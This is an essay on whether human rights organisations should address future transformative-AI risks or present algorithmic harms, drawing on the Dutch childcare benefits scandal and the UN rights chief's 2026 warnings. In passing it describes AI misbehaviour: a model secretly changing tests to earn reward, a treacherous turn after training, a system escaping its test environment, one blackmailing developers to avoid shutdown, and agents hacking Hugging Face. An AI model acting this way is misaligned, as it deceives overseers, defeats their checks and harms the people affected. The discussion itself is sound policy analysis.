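# Human rights organisations and transformative AI: whether to engage with future scenarios or present harms, and what hinders dialogue with AI safety researchers

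## The two communities and the question that divides them

Human rights organisations and AI safety researchers both want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but they have mostly worked on different harms. Human rights organisations have studied what AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and the wrongful denial of benefits. AI safety researchers have studied what far more capable systems might do, including the possibility that people lose control of them. Since 2019 some writers have called on human rights organisations, and on scholars in the humanities who share many of their concerns, to study those future scenarios too. Others think this would be a mistake. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made the question more pressing when he warned about advanced AI in September 2026.

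Most of the scenarios concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Experts disagree on whether and when it will arrive. The narrower term frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever their effect on society.

The disagreement became widely known in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that another group of researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Their objection is a form of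 the distraction argument, the claim that concern with future catastrophe takes attention, money or political will from present harms. In this debate, present harms are documented harms with identifiable victims.

### How human rights organisations work

The human rights community includes the UN human rights office, the UN's independent experts, the treaty bodies (committees that check whether states comply with the human rights treaties they have joined), advocacy groups, and lawyers and scholars who work from international human rights law. Their shared method is to find people who have suffered a wrong and document it well enough to withstand denial. They then identify which right the act violated and who had a duty to respect it, and press that duty-bearer, usually a state, to stop and make amends.

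Human rights organisations rely heavily on documentation. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, has a manual of fact-finding standards that covers the protection of witnesses and sources, and the *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring* lists eighteen basic principles, including accuracy, impartiality and doing no harm. Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for nearly three decades, built its strategy on reporting abuses credibly and then publicising them, according to *Can advocacy organizations and international courts advance human rights* (2025), Providence's review of his memoir. Roth told Laczo (2025), in *How to Battle Abusive Governments?*, that citing a treaty will not persuade people, and that an organisation has to show them conduct they feel "viscerally" to be wrong.

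States carry most of the legal duties. The main text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles, a 2011 standard that sets out the human rights duties of states and responsibilities of companies and ranks harms by severity. Under this standard, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing and answering for their effects on human rights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

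A Dutch case shows what the method produces when applied to an algorithm. The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance, so a family may have to return a surplus later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a risk classification model to pick out applications that were likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official Dutch documents to reconstruct how the model worked. The model's developers had compared correct and incorrect past applications and identified several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added points according to its weight, and the total was the risk score. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score,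 and the family's payments stopped as soon as its application was selected.

One of the factors was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty disagreed, arguing that a model that scores people on whether they are Dutch scores them on nationality, even if it does not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Amnesty's reading seems the natural one. Amnesty accepts that a state may consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to welfare, but objects to its use in deciding whom to suspect. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

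Once an official had taken up a file, ordinary rules caused most of the harm. The tax authorities could reclaim all of a family's benefits over a missing signature. If they had labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment by instalments. They also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their detection methods, which gave them a reason to seize it whether or not the accusation was true. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Some fell into debt, lost their homes or separated. The affair became public in 2018, and in January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over it.

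Amnesty followed the usual pattern of reporting a finding, naming the responsible state and demanding a remedy. It called for compensation for the discrimination, compulsory human rights assessments of public algorithms, and a binding ban on using nationality and ethnicity data in risk-scoring for law enforcement. Such a ban would draw a red line, meaning that the law would prohibit a use or behaviour of AI outright, whatever its benefits. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty policy officers Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva added that the state should hold those responsible to account. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* covers comparable systems in Denmark and France, as well as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued erroneous debts to welfare recipients.

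Amnesty itself called the model a small, though important, aspect of the Dutch scandal, and the number of victims is in doubt. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a notice on the Dutch government's website, about 69,000 people applied for redress, and the state recognised more than 43,000 as victims and granted each at least €30,000. But the newspaper NRC, as relayed in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), heard from seven sources that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. The government had counted them because it assumed that the tax authorities had stopped their payments without sending a letter, but many apparently did receive one. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the figure and said that it could draw no firm conclusion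 without reassessing every file. These doubts do not affect the finding about citizenship, but they show that harms can be documented to different degrees, which matters when critics contrast documented harm with speculation.

### Scholars in the humanities

The humanities participants in this debate are historians, philosophers, literary and critical scholars, and scholars of science and society who study AI as a social and cultural matter. Many share interests with AI ethics researchers, who study the injustice, bias and unaccountable power that come with AI systems in use. They focus less on proving violations than on asking which assumptions are built into a system and whose view of the world it reflects.

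Johnson's doctoral thesis in the history and philosophy of science, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), illustrates the approach. She argues that the tests engineers use to rate language models help shape what a model appears to be, as well as recording what it is. Instead of giving a model a single score, she compares the distribution of its answers to World Values Survey questions with the distribution of answers from people in different countries. On a question about objecting to homosexual neighbours, the answers of the model she tested were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. She can reach a result like this without identifying a victim or accusing a government, so the value of the humanities does not depend on the human rights method.

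### How AI safety works

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from capable AI systems. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the risks by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as designed, for instance by using it to help develop a biological weapon. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, though they may mean well. Systemic risks, such as the concentration of power in a few hands, arise as AI spreads through an economy and its institutions, and can do so even if nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions.

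The field's most characteristic case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal against its developers' instructions. Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software, rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests, and forbids it to change the tests. If the model changes a test anyway and nobody notices, it still receives the reward, and training strengthens the habit. This is a form of specification gaming, in which a system maximises the measure its developers chose but defeats the purpose behind it. A worse possibility is the treacherous turn, where a model behaves well throughout training and shows different priorities only in use, when it is capable enough to act on them. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that existing systems already showed early signs of such problems.

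Safety researchers start from a capability or failure that could do serious damage, estimate how likely and how bad the damage would be, and look for a technical safeguard or rule that would prevent it. One such capability is deception, which Grey and Segerie define as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs, so merely surprising people does not count. They also sort risks by severity, placing a biased hiring system among individual and local risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

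These numbers are persuasive largely because they are so big. An event that would affect a tenth of the world, about 800 million people, would still affect 800,000 in expectation if its probability were one in a thousand. But that result depends on the probability estimate, and there is no record of past cases to base it on. Another argument, specific to existential risk, does not depend on this calculation. People have usually made technologies safer after accidents, but no one could learn from an existential catastrophe, so prevention has to come first.

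Effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where it estimates they will do the most good, is a major funder of AI safety. Some of its supporters are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. People can worry about losing control of AI without being effective altruists or longtermists, since many of the scenarios would affect people alive today.

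Amnesty could start with affected families and trace the harm back to a model and a ministry, whereas a safety researcher starts with a mechanism that could cause harm and often has no victim to interview. Bristow and colleagues also see a difference in values. They describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, seeking to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Human rights law emphasises that each person holds rights, which a benefit to many others does not simply cancel.

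Yet the two communities' subjects overlap more than their methods do. Grey and Segerie class AI surveillance that gives a government authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential one. Human rights lawyers would recognise both as threats to human rights.

The term "two camps" is a simplification, since many people belong to both communities. Bristow and colleagues, who write about AI researchers and not about human rights bodies, argue that the stereotypes of safety and ethics researchers overlap and leave out many positions. They say both groups support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously. In 2024 they described the root disagreement as one about likelihood: safety researchers generally expected that someone would eventually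 be able to build agents beyond human control, while ethics researchers generally thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.

### Three questions, four answers

Likelihood is only part of what human rights organisations have to decide, and the argument over their role often runs three questions together.

Whether transformative AI is likely enough to matter is a question for forecasters and engineers, and human rights organisations have no special authority on it. It need not be probable to matter. Given the stakes, one person may think a one-in-ten chance within twenty years is ample reason to act, while another may want better than even odds before reassigning any staff.

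Someone convinced about the technology can still doubt that human rights organisations are the right people to work on it. If shaming depends on what the public feels viscerally, a model that might one day deceive its developers gives them little to work with. Grey and Segerie add that responsibility for systemic risks spreads across so many actors that traditional accountability frameworks become inadequate. Roth had acknowledged similar limits long before, writing in *Defending Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights* (2006) that Human Rights Watch's methodology worked well for certain types of economic and social rights issues and not for others. But human rights organisations also litigate, help to draft treaties, and know a good deal about what governments do with new means of control, in addition to producing reports and publicity. And there is still a duty-bearer when a machine is opaque.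 Amnesty International held the Dutch state responsible even though its civil servants could not see why the model had given an application a high score.

A human rights organisation that moves a researcher from present harms to future scenarios leaves some work on present harms undone, and there is always more of that work to do. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, about 19,000 parents had claimed additional damages by March 2026, and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that more than 4,000 people were on waiting lists for municipal support.

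How much an organisation loses by taking up AI scenarios depends partly on where the money comes from. In *Knowledge product on monitoring and responding to human rights violations* (2025), the Kenyan group KHRC counts persuading grant-makers to pay for urgent, unplanned cases among its greatest achievements, and it cites its work after the Solai dam disaster of 2018. If funders treated AI scenarios in the same way, the new work need not displace existing work, but it would if they moved a fixed sum from one to the other. Organisations whose influence rests on what they can document also stand to lose credibility. The distraction argument is about these losses. People who make it often add that transformative AI is improbable, but the argument does not depend on that, because even a real danger can draw resources away from other real harms.

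People take roughly four positions on this. Some hold that human rights organisations should work only on present harms, because those victims need help now and have few other advocates. Others would put present harms first, but have a few people follow the technology and stay ready to change course. A third group treats both as one problem, arguing that secrecy, haste and weak oversight can lead to a wrongful accusation of fraud as well as to a system that nobody controls. A fourth group considers future risk the urgent priority, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy every other right and there may be little time to prevent one.

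## What human rights bodies have said about advanced AI since 2019

### Early calls from scholars

In February 2019 Mathias Risse, a philosopher who directs Harvard's centre for human rights, published *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence: An Urgently Needed Agenda* in Human Rights Quarterly. He argued that human rights rest on the idea that human life is inviolable, which assumes that humans rank above other forms of life. Machines that were sentient and more intelligent than people, and perhaps one day morally better, would put that assumption in doubt. Risse conceded that such machines might never exist and that no one could yet grasp the question, but he still thought it urgent to put it on the agenda. He surveyed short- and medium-term threats as well as long-term ones, and wanted much more contact between people working on human rights and people building AI.

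A few months later, Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, looked three decades ahead. They focused mostly on artificial general intelligence, by which they meant algorithms that achieve something like superintelligence, and acknowledged that experts dispute whether anyone can build it. They asked what such machines and human beings would owe each other. They also raised some present concerns, citing reports on a Chinese police DNA database and on social media evidence in a war crimes trial. They said in a note that they had not covered algorithmic fairness, though it was widely discussed. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would fall under that heading.

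They also took up an argument from Risse's earlier article about whether a superintelligent machine would behave morally. David Hume held that reason serves our desires and does not choose them, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Immanuel Kant derived morality from reason itself. He thought a rational agent acts only on principles that everyone could adopt, which rules out theft, for example, because there would be no property if everybody stole. If Kant was right, a machine that reasoned well enough would have grounds to treat people decently. Relying on this would be unwise, because Kant's theory is contested and a machine might be very good at reaching its goals without reasoning about principles at all. If Hume was right, a machine's values have to come from whoever builds it, and human rights are one candidate.

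In 2019, an advocacy organisation could do little with this agenda, which asked what machines owe people. The question treats machines as possible bearers of duties, whereas human rights organisations hold states and companies to account. They could not document violations by machines that did not exist, or demand that those machines make amends.

James Dawes, a literature scholar, replied to the call in a 2020 essay in Human Rights Quarterly, *Speculative Human Rights: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Human*. The same issue had articles on torture, national war crimes units and genocidal rape in South Sudan, which are more typical topics for the field. By May 2024 the citation index Crossref listed 34 publications that cited Livingston and Risse, including work on legal personality, Indigenous perspectives and the management of football teams.

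### Systems already in use, 2021 to 2023

The UN human rights office was concentrating on AI that governments and companies were already using. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. According to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, she wanted it to last at least until adequate safeguards were in place, and she wanted a ban on applications that could not be used in compliance with international human rights law.

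Bachelet warned that AI could have "negative, even catastrophic, effects" if people used it without enough regard for how it affects human rights. AI safety researchers would class most of her concern as misuse or systemic risk, not misalignment.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached a much wider public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was too short to cover harms that had already happened. It also proposed no measures, so a human rights organisation that wanted to respond could only agree or disagree with the priority it gave to extinction risk.

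In November 2023 Volker Türk, who had succeeded Bachelet, wrote an open letter about the AI Act, which the European Union was still negotiating. Civic Space Watch's *UNITED NATIONS* (2023) records that he commended the EU's ambition and described the proposal as an opportunity to strengthen the protection of people's rights. He expected the law to influence regulation elsewhere. He addressed his September 2026 letter to states in general and to the companies themselves.

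### Long-term risk becomes a human rights subject

By 2025 some people in the human rights community were giving some attention to long-term risk. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, said that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously but that artificial general intelligence should not be the sole focus. A group can hold this view without deciding how likely superintelligence is, as long as it thinks the chance is not negligible.

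Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and High Commissioner for Human Rights from 1997 to 2002, went further. In October 2025 she signed a call, organised by the Future of Life Institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The preamble listed losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity alongside possible extinction, so the call would have been more useful to a human rights lawyer than the 2023 statement.

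The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, approached advanced AI through corporate responsibility when it responded to a consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four priorities, all of which concern the conditions under which AI poses "systemic, cross-border, and potentially irreversible risks". This concern with irreversibility resembles the safety researchers' argument that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, but it does not depend on assuming superintelligence. IHRB also asked what leverage anyone would have over a major AI company that refused to take part or comply, and warned that a governance system without an answer would lack credibility.

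Türk was still putting inequality and bias first in early 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February, he warned that without urgent guardrails AI could deepen inequality, amplify bias and fuel real-world harm, according to Sharma (2026) in *UN rights chief*. He offered human rights as a framework for designing and using AI safely, and described AI's impact as ultimately a matter of power. His office's report of 18 June 2026 on digital technologies took human rights due diligence as its foundation, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

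### Türk's speech of 7 September 2026

The change came in September, when Türk (2026) said in *HRC 63*, his opening statement to a session of the UN Human Rights Council, that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He gave as examples of AI that is too powerful a system that escapes its test environment and one that blackmails developers to stop them from turning it off.

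The examples do not quite establish his conclusion, since a system may escape because its testers built a weak enclosure. In that case, they may need a stronger enclosure more than a less capable system. But the examples do show how the discussion had moved since 2019. Risse had written about machines that nobody had built, whereas Türk was referring to behaviour that developers had already reported.

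UN rights chief Volker Turk did not define the "existential risk" he warned AI could pose. When reporters asked what he meant, a spokeswoman said failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. She said the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face suggested that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards.

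Türk's office seems to use "existential" more loosely than safety researchers do, for harm that would threaten the basic workings of a society. A country could lose its electricity for months and suffer terribly without coming near an existential catastrophe in the researchers' sense. The speech was a large step for a High Commissioner, but it would be wrong to read it as endorsing the view that AI is likely to kill everyone.

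Türk relied on industry insiders' warnings about the danger, yet in the same passage he attacked the "handful of men" who hold almost unlimited power over AI. He told the council that when these men talk about freedom, they mean little more than the freedom to exploit people's data. Relying on insiders is a problem for anyone who suspects that companies exaggerate the power of their products. Türk accepted the insiders' warning but rejected their claim to manage the danger themselves. That position is coherent, because a chemical company's engineers may know best how its plant could explode, but that doesn't mean the company should write the safety rules.

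His main demands were that the countries hosting AI companies and those in the supply chain agree on red lines, that someone independent verify what the companies do, and that the companies work together much more closely on security. He wanted "cast iron guarantees" on safety before it was too late, and promised to write to the companies within days. He said governments and companies also had to consider what AI does to employment, democracy and the environment.

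This was one passage in a half-hour speech mostly about wars, repression and discrimination. Elsewhere in the speech, Türk discussed AI as a more familiar kind of threat. He was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and he joined calls to prohibit weapons that can kill without human involvement. He described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. He also planned to use human rights as an early warning tool, by improving his office's ability to spot tensions before they erupt in violence.

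Türk's warning about existential risk made headlines, as in Katanich (2026), *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. The UN left it out of the edited video behind UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, which runs for just under seven minutes. The video includes his call for guarantees "before it is too late", but someone who watched only this version would not learn what he feared it might soon be too late to prevent. The editors also cut his remarks on employment and democracy, so they may simply have been short of time.

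### The open letter of 14 September 2026

AI risk became front-page news in the week between the speech and the letter. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed that companies slow development. Türk had already given his speech before either event, but his letter responded to Amodei. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, reports that he welcomed the proposal and industry self-regulation in general, but insisted that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

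The demands in the letter are more specific than those in the speech. As Global Issues reports, Türk asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to:

- require the companies to report serious incidents;
- verify the capabilities of AI systems;
- make human rights due diligence compulsory;
- align their rules, so that competition between jurisdictions does not become a race to the bottom.

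Türk aimed the last demand particularly at the United States and China, since he identified companies there as being at the forefront. He also wanted all UN member states to build a consensus on AI governance through multilateral institutions. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, he asked states and companies to base that governance on international human rights law.

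None of these measures would halt the development of AI. A government that adopted them all would know more about what its companies were building and could hold them responsible for assessing the consequences. The effect of verification would depend on what happened after a bad result, for example whether the regulator could stop a model's release.

Türk connected present and future harm by describing what a failure would do to people's rights. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, relays his warning that failures of systems that carry out tasks autonomously could paralyse essential services, disrupt communications, undermine democratic institutions and leave whole populations without drinking water, heating or financial services. Whatever caused a water shortage, a human rights lawyer can ask who had a duty to secure the supply and who should have foreseen the failure.

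Türk treated some of the danger as already present. According to Newsbeast, he believed that AI was increasing the speed and scale of armed conflict and weakening the safeguards against the development of weapons of mass destruction. Global Issues lists the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security among those he considered under threat. For Türk, AI safety includes protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations, as well as preventing the destruction of humanity. This is much broader than what most safety researchers mean by the term, and it would make many of the concerns of AI ethics part of AI safety.

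His appeal to the future does not require longtermism, because it also concerns people whom human rights law already protects. He wrote of irreversible change that would affect "generations of humanity to come", but also of the generation now entering adulthood, who will inherit the consequences of decisions in which they have no say.

The letter connects the two kinds of harm less fully in its remedies. Most of Türk's demands concern frontier AI companies and the few states that host them. The Dutch tax authorities' risk model was far from frontier AI, and the Netherlands did not host a leading AI laboratory. Requiring frontier companies to report incidents would not have helped the families whose payments stopped. Compulsory due diligence could have helped them, but only if it also applied to public bodies and less advanced systems. A government could therefore do most of what Türk asked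 of it and still leave much present harm unaddressed.

The politics were also difficult in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement Türk needed most. Newsbeast reports that Donald Trump and senior Republicans opposed the slowdown Amodei had proposed. In China, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's intervention as a tactic to preserve American technological superiority, while the foreign ministry called for cooperation instead of confrontation. These were all responses to Amodei rather than to Türk.

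### The call for a moratorium

Some civil society groups wanted more than regulation. By early October 2026, more than 60 organisations and individual experts combined had backed a joint call for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

On 9 October the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda announced that it had joined a call for a global moratorium (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). Other supporters included national, regional and international groups, some of them members of IFEX, an international network that defends freedom of expression. Such groups usually deal with censorship and attacks on journalists, so their support is evidence that worry about frontier AI had spread beyond the safety organisations.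 It is weaker evidence that their daily work had changed, since a group can sign a joint call without assigning any staff to the subject.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights conduct, also carried an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The title is far more dramatic than anything Türk had written, but it does not necessarily express the centre's own view, because the centre publishes opinion from across the business and human rights movement. Weeks earlier, it had run articles on the harms of data centres and on new protections for platform workers.

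A moratorium on frontier AI would be very different from the one Bachelet proposed in 2021, which would have suspended systems that seriously endangered people's rights, however advanced they were. That could have included a crude scoring model in a welfare office. A frontier moratorium would cover only the most capable models, so it would leave the scoring model running, and it could apply before a model had harmed anyone. Both measures would cover a frontier model that was already endangering people's rights, but an organisation could reasonably support either one and reject the other.

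### Who changed, and how far

The clearest change is in Türk's own statements. In February he spoke mainly of inequality and bias, and in September he added the possibility of an existential catastrophe without withdrawing anything he had said before. His proposed remedies changed less. His call for compulsory due diligence extends what his office had recommended in June, and independent verification and red lines are familiar ideas in human rights work. The new step was to apply these remedies to the development of the most capable models before anyone had traced a mass violation of rights to one of them.

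Risse's 2019 questions about whether machines might deserve moral consideration, and what people would owe them, later received less attention. Türk did not raise them and focused on the companies that build the machines and the governments that fail to control them. This focus probably made the subject easier for human rights organisations to take up, because it gave them a duty-bearer again.

As High Commissioner, Türk speaks only for his own office. He can urge states, treaty bodies and advocacy groups to follow him, but he cannot set their priorities. Organisations such as Amnesty International decide for themselves how to divide their staff between work on welfare algorithms and work on frontier models.

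## Whether talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money from present harms

The distraction argument contains three claims: that talk of future catastrophe makes the public less worried about present harms, that it diverts money and staff from work on them, and that it leads legislators to neglect them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the public might worry about both present and future harms while a foundation moves its grants from the former to the latter.

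Jenna Burrell, then research director at the American institute Data & Society, made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023), a week after the 2023 statement on extinction. She wrote that a warning about the near future creates urgency, but nobody can disprove it because the events have not happened yet. She thought this suited the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the EU's draft AI law, which dealt with privacy, copyright and police use of AI, might drive his company out of Europe, and he then signed the extinction statement.

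Since then AI agents have done damage that their developers did not intend, as in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. An opinion piece on the South African technology site ITWeb attributes such incidents to excessive permissions, exposed credentials and inadequate supervision, all of which investigators can trace to someone's decision. It argues that saying a system has "gone rogue" hides the people who gave it access. The author agrees that future risks deserve investigation, but fears that an agenda built around hypothetical superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

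Yet such incidents also weaken the contrast between present and future harm. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, and safety researchers had worried about that kind of failure for years.

### Public concern

If reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, those who have just read about it should rate such harms as less likely or less serious than other people do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

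The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The immediate risks included bias, misinformation and job losses.

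The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value indicates how likely such a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
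| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

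The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible, and ratings of immediate risks mostly rose slightly. The exception came in May, when participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. June was not an exact repeat, though, because participants rated all the statements, whereas those in May rated only one about each kind of risk.

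The experiments are good evidence against a large and general fall in concern, but they do not rule out a small one. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the article's title makes. Participants in every group of the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so. If talk of catastrophe had already displaced concern about present harms by 2024, one would expect the opposite.

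Five headlines are a short exposure, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Because the researchers chose what each group read, the study also leaves out editors' decisions about what to publish, which matter most to the distraction argument. An editor with room for one story about AI may print the one about extinction and drop the one about a welfare algorithm. Readers would then never hear about the algorithm, even though their concern about present harms had not fallen. Detecting this would require counting stories over several years and finding out what editors had turned down.

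The experiments also cannot show how a foundation divides its budget or a parliament its time. Participants can rate every risk highly, but a funder cannot give the same dollar to two causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

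### Money and staff

Grant records could confirm that money has moved if they showed funders cutting human rights grants as they increased spending on AI safety. Evidence that the two fields get their money from separate sources would count against the claim.

Spending on AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund compiles largely from public information, lists thirteen funders. They gave an estimated $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. These figures are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

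Human rights organisations have been losing funding. The US government had been the largest donor to human rights work for decades until the Trump administration cut nearly all foreign aid in early 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026). Investigations into abuses stopped and victims lost support. A survey covering more than 50 countries, reported in Inter Press Service's *US Funding Freeze Triggers Global Crisis in Human Rights and Democracy* (2025), found that the freeze had directly affected 67 per cent of the civil society organisations that responded. Of those, 40 per cent lost between a quarter and half of their budgets. Just Security's *Who Will Stand for Human Rights* cites a Human Rights Funders Network estimate that worldwide human rights funding would be $1.9 billion lower in 2026 than in 2023.

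Digital rights groups, which work on issues like censorship and surveillance, were especially exposed to US funding cuts. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, got a significant part of its annual budget from the US government and says its whole field relied heavily on the same source. Free Press Unlimited, a press freedom organisation, estimates the US cuts to freedom of expression programmes at $1.7 billion or more.

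The UN human rights office also ran short of money in 2025. It received $191.5 million of its approved regular budget of $246 million, and $257.8 million of the $500 million it had sought in voluntary contributions, according to fundsforNGOs (2026), a site about grants for charities. The total, about $449 million, was not much more than Coefficient Giving alone spent on AI safety and related risks that year.

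Human rights groups lost government aid as part of much wider cuts, so the stark contrast in funding is not evidence that AI safety took their money. Total development aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the DAC-CSO Reference Group's *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*. Ron (2025), in *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold*, recalls that he and his colleagues began to worry about the human rights movement's reliance on Western governments about ten years earlier, well before AI safety had much money.

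The private donors are mostly different too. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten American foundations pledge $500 million over five years for work on AI in democracy, education, culture, employment and security. None of the ten is among Manifund's thirteen funders. Their pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of Manifund's 2025 total for AI safety, though the foundations may pay for similar work in other ways.

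A donor who stopped funding AI safety would not necessarily fund human rights work instead. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that in July 2026 the funder announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. If Coefficient Giving's AI spending displaces anything, it is more likely to displace spending on global health than on litigation over welfare algorithms.

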